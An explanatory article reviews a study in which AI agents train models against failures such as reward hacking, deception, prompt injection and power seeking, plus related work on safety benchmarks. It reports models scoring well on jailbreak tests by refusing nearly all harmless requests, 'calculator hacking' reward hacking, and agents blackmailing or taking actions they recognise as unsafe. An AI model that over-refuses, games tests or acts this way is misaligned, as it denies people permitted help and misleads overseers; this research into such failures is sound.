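The first version of *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, includes the figures for each failure. The last column gives the result for the best human idea that passed the capability check, or 0% where no idea both passed and improved every benchmark. Researchers submitted no ideas for three of the failures.

| Failure | Headroom closed by agents | Size of the larger model tested | Best human idea |
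|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% | 2 times | 0% |
| Deception | 82% | 4.5 times | 51% |
| Prompt injection | 79% | 2 times | 2% |
| Jailbreaks | 67% | 1.8 times | 10% |
| Social bias | 60% | 2 times | 0% |
| Privacy violation | 57% | 3.7 times | – |
| Power seeking | 41% | 4.7 times | 0% |
| Hallucination | 40% | 2.7 times | – |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | 2 times | – |
| Sycophancy | 26% | 2 times | 12% |

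The low figure for sycophancy combines very different results from three benchmarks. The best method closed 68% of the headroom on a feedback test and 33% on a second benchmark, so it must have closed less than 10% on the third.

For all ten failures, the agents' top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. The gains persisted when the team applied the methods to larger models, though the largest had only 14 billion parameters. For example, the deception method reduced deception in Gemma-2-9B, which is 4.5 times the size of the original target.

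The capability check was fairly lenient: a method usually failed only if a score fell by more than about 11 to 13 points. IFEval scores fell for all ten reported methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, including those for deception and hallucination. The reward-hacking method also lowered the GSM8K score by 10 points. The first version of the paper described the methods as preserving general capability, and the later version changed this to "largely preserving" it.

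### How much reached the audit

The team chose which methods to audit partly by their held-out scores, so Petri was a more independent test than those scores. The trained models behaved better than the untrained ones for almost every combination of failure and conversation length, and the larger models showed the same pattern.

For deception and prompt injection, Chen and colleagues also audited methods from different parts of the agents' ranking. The ranking includes only methods that passed the capability check and improved every hill-climbing benchmark. Each score below comes from 100 three-turn conversations, and lower is better.

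| Method | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom of the ranking | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Best | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The prompt-injection result carried over well to the audit. The best method closed 79% of the headroom on the benchmarks, and its audit score fell by 6.6 of a possible 7.7 points, or 86%. For deception, the figures were 82% on the benchmarks but only 28% in the audit. These percentages are only roughly comparable, because the benchmarks measure the share of correct answers and the audit uses grades from 1 to 10, but the difference is large. Two methods with similar benchmark results can leave very different amounts of bad behaviour in conversation.

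Methods in the middle of the ranking already achieved most of the improvement in the audits. For deception, the best method was no safer than the middle one. The benchmarks may have offered little further guidance by that point, or small models may have been near the limit of what 30 minutes of training could achieve. Audit scores may also keep improving slowly, but four methods per failure are too few to tell. A deception method at the bottom of the ranking slightly improved every benchmark score but made the model's audit score significantly worse than before training.

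### Gains that did not transfer

Some methods did not even improve scores on other benchmarks that test for the same failure. In one experiment, the agents tried to raise the score on a single prompt-injection benchmark. Their best method closed 70.9% of the headroom there, but only 2.0% on one unseen prompt-injection benchmark and −11.9% on another, where it made the model worse.

The team repeated the test on a larger scale with jailbreaks. Each of three groups of eight agents worked on a different benchmark. The typical agent's best method closed 69.3% of the headroom on HarmBench, 24.2% on JailbreakBench and 79.2% on StrongREJECT. When the team tested each group's winning method on three held-out benchmarks, the average score changed by no more than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

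A model can also score well on a jailbreak benchmark by refusing almost everything. On HarmBench, the methods that the team rejected for refusing too many harmless requests closed 80.1% of the headroom, while the methods it accepted closed 28.6%. In the worst case, the model complied with only 6% of harmless requests. Requiring agents to improve several benchmarks at once makes narrow tricks less useful, but it wouldn't necessarily stop this one, since refusing everything raises the score on all of them.

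Even with several benchmarks, a higher score did not always mean better behaviour in the audit. In extra searches, the team let the agents train only methods that another model judged sufficiently novel. For sycophancy, the novel method beat the ordinary one on the benchmarks but did worse under Petri, where it was barely better than the untrained model. For power seeking, the novel method only matched the ordinary one on the benchmarks but was much safer under Petri.

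### Comparison with researchers' ideas

For the human comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. They had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and on average passed it after 6.4 hours.

The researchers couldn't test or revise their ideas, whereas the agents tried about 150 methods per failure and kept the best. Part of the agents' advantage therefore comes from having more attempts, and choosing the highest of many noisy scores exaggerates that advantage. Human ideas with a zero in the table may still have been useful. The only one for power seeking closed 23% of the headroom but failed the capability check.

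The same check affects the comparison on deception. Anthropic says Claude's best method did 20% better than the best human proposal. That figure matches a comparison of Claude's 82% with 68%, but the human proposal that scored 68% failed the check. The best human proposal that passed scored 51%.

Starting from a researcher's idea didn't help the agents. They reached similar scores in the 30 runs that began with one and the 30 that didn't.

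### Training against the audit itself

In further experiments, the agents tried to improve Petri scores directly, across ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once. After a week, the average score had fallen from 6.20 to 4.92 for a 32-billion-parameter model and from 6.54 to 4.30 for a 72-billion-parameter model. Excessive refusal was again the main obstacle. With the smaller model, it accounted for 69 of the 73 rejected submissions, including the one with the largest safety gain.

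Claude Sonnet 5 then created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Training on about 2,400 examples closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri score, compared with 72% for the released model. This result isn't directly comparable to the failed production test in April because the two measured different things. The agent could see the audit scores and choose the data that improved them most, so the audit no longer provides independent evidence of transfer. A test in real use or with a different kind of audit would provide that evidence.

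### Evidence from other studies

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared the safety scores of existing models instead of training a model to improve them. It tested up to 22 models on four benchmarks for AI agents, including AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. After adjustment for general knowledge, safety on AgentHarm had a rank correlation of 0.72 with resistance to jailbreaks on a separate test, but only 0.13 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios.

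This fits the August study's emphasis on shared mechanisms, because AgentHarm and the jailbreak test both measure compliance with harmful requests, while a model in the blackmail scenarios does harm that nobody asked for. But only 19 models had the necessary scores, too few to rule out a moderate correlation with blackmail. Wang and colleagues had already seen an apparent trade-off between AgentHarm and another benchmark, R-Judge, disappear in a larger sample. The correlation was −0.64 among seven models and 0.02 among 18.

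The benchmarks also ranked the models differently. Llama-3.1-8B was the safest of 18 models on AgentHarm, but on R-Judge, which tests whether models recognise unsafe behaviour in records of agents' actions, it correctly labelled only 4% of the harmless records as safe. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a model can score well because it is too weak to complete the tasks. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a review of 40 benchmarks, likewise found that different benchmarks can produce contradictory rankings. It also describes agents that recognise an action as unsafe and take it anyway, so a test of recognition may not predict what a model will do.

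Later training can weaken the connection further. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) compared seven safety benchmarks with the harmful behaviour that models developed during reinforcement learning. Most did not predict that behaviour. A sycophancy benchmark predicted it, but only where models could earn reward by working out what the user wanted to hear. Chen and colleagues did not test whether their improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

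The most direct evidence about ordinary use comes from OpenAI. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations to compare two ways of predicting whether a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common when a new GPT-5 model was released. One used OpenAI's standard tests, which consisted of real prompts that had previously caused problems. The other took ordinary conversations with an earlier model and had the new model write the next reply.

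For types of disallowed content whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the difficult prompts predicted the direction of change correctly 54% of the time, barely better than chance, while the replayed conversations did so 92% of the time. These results are less encouraging than August's but don't contradict them. The August agents trained models specifically to reduce each failure, which may produce larger and more consistent changes than those between two releases. Petri is also more like the difficult prompts than everyday use, because its auditor tries to provoke bad behaviour. A better Petri score may therefore be only weak evidence about how often a model misbehaves with ordinary users.

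Replaying conversations also has limits. For GPT-5.4, it gave no better estimates of rates overall than assuming that nothing had changed since the previous model, partly because many rates had hardly moved. Its largest error was for "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking first seen in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute most such errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as in how tools behave.

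Outside evaluators usually don't have access to a company's conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) considers public conversations as a substitute. When the OpenAI team tried this with WildChat, a public dataset, the predictions were weaker but still informative.
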